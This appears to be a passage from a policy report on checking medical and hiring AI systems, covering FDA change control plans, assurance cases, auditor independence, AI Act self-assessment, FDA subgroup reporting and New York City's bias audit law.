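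*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan can cover changes that improve performance for a defined subpopulation. The manufacturer should test on data from several sites, kept separate from the training data, and show that results it wasn't trying to change have not become worse. The plan should also state what will trigger action after release, including changes in a subpopulation's results, and when the manufacturer will return to the earlier version. If an update misses the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

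The plan's limits affect how a manufacturer should treat a poorly served group. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the August 2025 guidance replaced, gives the example of authorising a device for a subpopulation after retraining on more data from that group. But the subpopulation had to be within the device's original indicated population, and changes generally had to leave the indications unchanged. A manufacturer whose device is indicated for all adults could therefore plan an improvement for people over 70, but one that had limited the device to people under 70 would probably need a new submission to add the older group.

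### Deciding on each update

The FDA leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn such a plan into explicit rules, which give every retrained model one of four outcomes:

- **Reject:** the model is below a safety minimum.
- **Clinical review:** it is close to the minimum, or clearly worse than the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval:** it performs well enough, but the incoming data have changed moderately or there are concerns such as bias, so it needs closer monitoring.
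- **Approve:** it passes every check.

A separate alarm signals that the model already in use may be unsafe. The most serious situation is an alarm combined with rejection of the proposed replacement, because no other model is ready to take over.

The researchers tested the rules on a sepsis model over eleven rounds of retraining, with a minimum sensitivity of 0.65. They designed the later rounds to provoke each outcome:

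| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients from one hospital | 0.723–0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from another hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme false measurements | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 0.824 | Approve | No |
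| 10 | 25,000 patients, most sepsis cases relabelled as healthy | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

The decision in round 8 looks like a mistake. The rules require clinical review if sensitivity falls below 0.708, which is 0.015 less than the first model's 0.723. The model in round 7 went to review for this reason, but the slightly worse one in round 8 was approved.

The tolerance is also very small for a test of this size. If sepsis was as common among the 4,067 test patients as in the first training set, about 360 of them had it, and a drop of 0.015 in sensitivity would mean missing five or six more of them. Afdideh and colleagues describe all the thresholds as illustrative and recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples, but sensitivity is calculated only from patients with sepsis, so the relevant sample here is about 360 patients rather than 4,067.

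A second test, on a program that outlines brain tumours, used real differences between patients. The program's score on a fixed test set rose to 0.742 in round 7, then fell to 0.698 as the researchers added more scans taken before surgery. The rules rejected all five later versions because they were worse than the one already released. This is a warning that more data can make a model worse when the new cases differ from the old. But the fixed test set contained only patients scanned after treatment, so better results on scans of patients awaiting surgery would not have counted.

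Each test reused a fixed test set in every round, which makes versions easy to compare but doesn't replace testing on fresh cases. Neither test applied the four decisions to separate groups. The sepsis test tracked one simple bias score, and the tumour test had no measure of fairness. A group that made up 5% of sepsis cases could lose 20 points of sensitivity without breaching the overall tolerance. To catch this, a hospital would have to apply the minimum, the comparison with earlier versions and the alarm to each group.

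## Who checks the evidence, and what the checks have missed

After all the tests are done, someone still has to argue that the system is good enough to release, and that argument can fail even if every figure in it is correct. An assurance case puts the argument in writing so that others can look for its weak points. It consists of a top claim, the sub-claims that support it, the evidence for each sub-claim, and the doubts that remain.

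Engineers have written such cases for oil platforms, railways and aircraft for decades. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for machine learning called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope of the argument to deployment, and supplies a template argument for each.

### An assurance case for one claim

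Suppose a program looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs taken at doctors' surgeries. The developer claims that it finds at least 80% of melanomas in patients over 70. A short assurance case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test patients resemble future patients | 200 patients over 70 with confirmed melanoma, from 12 surgeries that supplied no training data | All 12 surgeries are in cities |
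| The recorded diagnoses are right | Two pathologists separately examined every tissue sample | Doctors took samples only from moles that they or the program found suspicious |
| The program finds more than 80% | It found 174 of the 200 (87%, p < 0.01) | Only nine of the patients were over 90 |
| The tested version is the one on sale | A log of all model files | The developer keeps the log |

The doubt about the diagnoses is the most serious. If the doctor and the program both missed a melanoma, nobody took a sample, so that patient isn't among the 200. With 20 such patients, the program would have found 174 of 220 melanomas, or 79%, and the top claim would be false. The developer could address this doubt by checking a cancer registry two years later for the patients the program cleared.

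A reviewer should also look for missing sub-claims. This case has none about photographs that the program rejects as too blurred. If staff retook all of them during the test but seldom have time to in a busy surgery, the program will find fewer melanomas in practice.

An assurance case is of little use if its writers have already decided what it will conclude. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that work on the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The inquiry also criticised the company hired as independent adviser for failing to check the work properly.

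### Who does the checking

The developer's own staff, an auditor whom the developer pays, or a public authority can check the evidence. Each has different access and different reasons to be strict:

| | Developer's staff | Auditor paid by the developer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including failed versions | What the contract allows | What the law allows |
| Independence | None | Limited, since the developer can hire someone else next time | Usually high, though politicians set the budget |
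| Cost | Lowest | A fee for each audit | Public money or fees, and scarce experts |
| Incentive | Get the product released | Keep the client without losing its reputation | Avoid a scandal, which can cause delays |

Schweighofer and colleagues write that the reliability of an assessment depends on the institution's independence and the assessors' objectivity and qualifications. They also state that TÜV AUSTRIA's own certificate is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the assessment that the AI Act requires. Buyers could easily mistake it for an accredited certificate or for the AI Act assessment.

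Good evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors systematically reported figures just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits could use the same arrangement, with developers paying into a central fund and auditors assigned to them at random.

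Even an honest auditor may have seen very little of the system being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, proposes standard levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, based on the auditor's access, evidence and methods. It also warns against judging a whole system by a test of one component. A certificate for a high-stakes system could state this level on its first page, so that a hospital, for example, would know whether the auditor ran the program or only read documentation about it.

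### The dispute over self-assessment in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers may assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, argue that this contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, particularly in areas such as education, employment, migration and law enforcement. They call for mandatory outside audits that are repeated during the system's life and involve affected communities. Two of the nine people who signed the paper work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from this proposal, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

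Self-assessment is meant to reduce the administrative burden. The Act limits outside assessment at first because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have mainly worked on product safety, where the risks are different. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to more uses later.

An inexperienced assessor working through hundreds of hiring programs would cause delays and might approve bad ones, giving buyers false confidence. But self-assessment works best when mistakes come to light afterwards, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns that a program was at fault. Authorities could choose a few technical files at random each year and have someone repeat the tests. This would cost far less than auditing every system, and any developer might still be checked.

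### What the public can see of the FDA's evidence

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale, which should be a stronger check than self-assessment. However, it publishes only a summary of the evidence behind each decision, so outsiders can't see most of what it reviewed.

In 2021 Wu and other researchers, mostly at Stanford, examined the summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Seventeen (13%) mentioned performance in demographic subgroups, and 37 (28%) reported testing at more than one site. These counts are slightly uncertain because the summaries can be hard to interpret. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* revisited these devices and reports that human readers agreed with each other 91% of the time on a further set of summaries.

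*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 summaries (8.7%) gave results by subgroup, 17 of them by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. The number of test sites appeared in 18.4% of summaries, and at least three-quarters of those devices had two or more, so between 14% and 18% of all the devices had more than one reported site. The two reviews may have used different counting methods, so the lower figures don't prove that reporting got worse, but they show no sign of improvement.

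*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices from 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity. A doctor can learn from this information who took part in the tests, but not how well the device worked for each group.

A result missing from the summary may still be in the confidential file. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, partly separated what companies hadn't tested from what they hadn't published. They sorted the 903 devices listed by August 2024 by what the public documents said about clinical performance studies:

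| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 (56%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly not done | 218 (24%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 (20%) | 13 (7.2%) |

A reader can be sure that no such study took place only for the 218 devices, and even those may have passed laboratory tests. Companies provided data on sex subgroups for 145 of the 505 devices with a study, and on age subgroups for 117. For the rest, companies may have analysed the subgroups without publishing the results, or may never have analysed them.

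The recall figures are only weak evidence in favour of clinical studies. About two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI.

Doctors won't find much more subgroup data in medical journals. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies, covering 52 products, gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the results for it. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

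Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could perform for a subgroup without this showing in the overall figure. If S is the overall sensitivity, x is the group's share of the patients, and the disease is equally common in every group, the worst case is that all the missed patients belong to that group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S)/x

For one chest X-ray product, the average sensitivity across studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. The product could have found as few as 66% of the ill women if all the patients it missed were women. Asian patients typically made up about 14% of the patients in datasets that recorded ethnicity. The product could have missed every ill patient in a group that small and still had an overall sensitivity of 84%, though nobody suspects that it did.

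Registered clinical trials also provide little of the missing evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a study from August 2026, looked for registered trials linked to the devices. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, it found 34 trials, and manufacturers ran 94% of them. Only 27%, or about nine trials, reported any subgroup analysis. Companies may have run other tests without registering them.

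Before buying an AI system, a hospital can go beyond public documents and ask the manufacturer for results by subgroup and site. It can treat a refusal as a reason to choose another product.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to solve the problem by making audits public. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. The audit must compare how often the tool selects or gives high scores to people of each sex and ethnic group. Employers must post a summary online and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum for the ratio between groups, so an employer can publish results showing a large gap and keep using the tool.

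Few employers have posted audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

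Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but an audit that shows a large gap could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. Employers with too little data may use data from other employers, or test data. In some audits, the test data were scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool. One auditor declared whether tools had passed its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

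Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

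Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that stated how many applicants lacked this information. In 70% of the comparisons, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. The figure falls to 28% if these applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the rest.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review calling it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff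 found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

According to a summary of the review on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify breaches when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Those employers most need checking. A city could address this problem by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such tools, with a penalty for false answers. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions.

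### What auditors find when they look inside

Auditors who can see the data and development records find faults that a published summary would not show. Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen in practice, including the vague domain definitions described earlier. Some developers used test sets too small to support a confident conclusion. Others skipped the statistical test or based it on wrong assumptions.

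The auditors also found leakage. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and the test data, and others had rescaled the whole dataset before splitting it. Bias also went unnoticed or unaddressed. Some datasets contained too few people from certain groups. Some teams looked mainly at cases where the model did what they expected, and some ignored signs of a systematic weakness because the overall score seemed good enough.

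The white paper doesn't report how many systems the auditors examined or how common each mistake was, and TÜV AUSTRIA earns money from audits. The paper's list of mistakes is still useful to a developer preparing for an audit. Owotogbe and colleagues would have auditors ask whether the data include all the people and conditions a claim covers, and enough of each, which would catch several of these mistakes.

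When Autischer and colleagues first tried to certify EmoPy, the emotion recognition program, they worked mainly from documents and discovered the model's very low confidence only after rebuilding the program and running it. They conclude that an assessor needs both documents and technical tests, and point out that the Fraunhofer catalogue relies mainly on documents. They also found it easier to produce accurate documents while developing the new version than to reconstruct them afterwards.

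The fault the researchers discovered probably made little difference to visitors, since the film follows the leading emotion regardless of confidence. The poor result for people over 70, which emerged in tests on the new version, was more serious, but the researchers were judging their own work and approved that version. An outside assessor with the same figures might have refused to approve it.

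### Who should decide how large a gap is acceptable

An outside assessor also needs a rule for when a gap is too large. The AI Act doesn't supply one, so the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC may end up setting it.

Davis and Schmidt see good reasons to use standards. Lawmakers can keep the law general and leave the details to specialists, who can revise a standard more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute. Companies that follow the standard can be more confident that they comply with the law. European bodies can also start from the EU's fundamental rights, whereas an international body has to find wording acceptable to countries that disagree about them.

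The objection is that deciding what error rate is acceptable for a minority is a political question. According to Berendt and colleagues, neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Large international companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while civil society groups and academics are often only observers. Under the Act, participants must seek a balanced representation of interests, but a standard can be adopted without it.

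So far, the technical documents have mostly left open what bias is and how far developers should reduce it. Davis and Schmidt report this gap in two documents from 2024, a recommendation on data quality and a specification on unwanted bias. They fear that later standards will be either too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of uses.

It seems sensible to divide the task between technical experts and a public authority. Engineers and statisticians are well placed to standardise how developers define a test sample, calculate an interval and report results for each group. The public authority should decide whether a program may miss five more cancers per hundred in one group than in another, and it should have to hear the people affected and give its reasons. Deciding use by use would be slow, so the authority could start with the uses where errors do the most damage.

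Public control also has a drawback, because a later government can abolish the threshold, as the EEOC plans to do with its part of the four-fifths guideline. But people who object know who is making the decision and can challenge it in court or vote for someone else, which they can't do when a technical committee sets the threshold.
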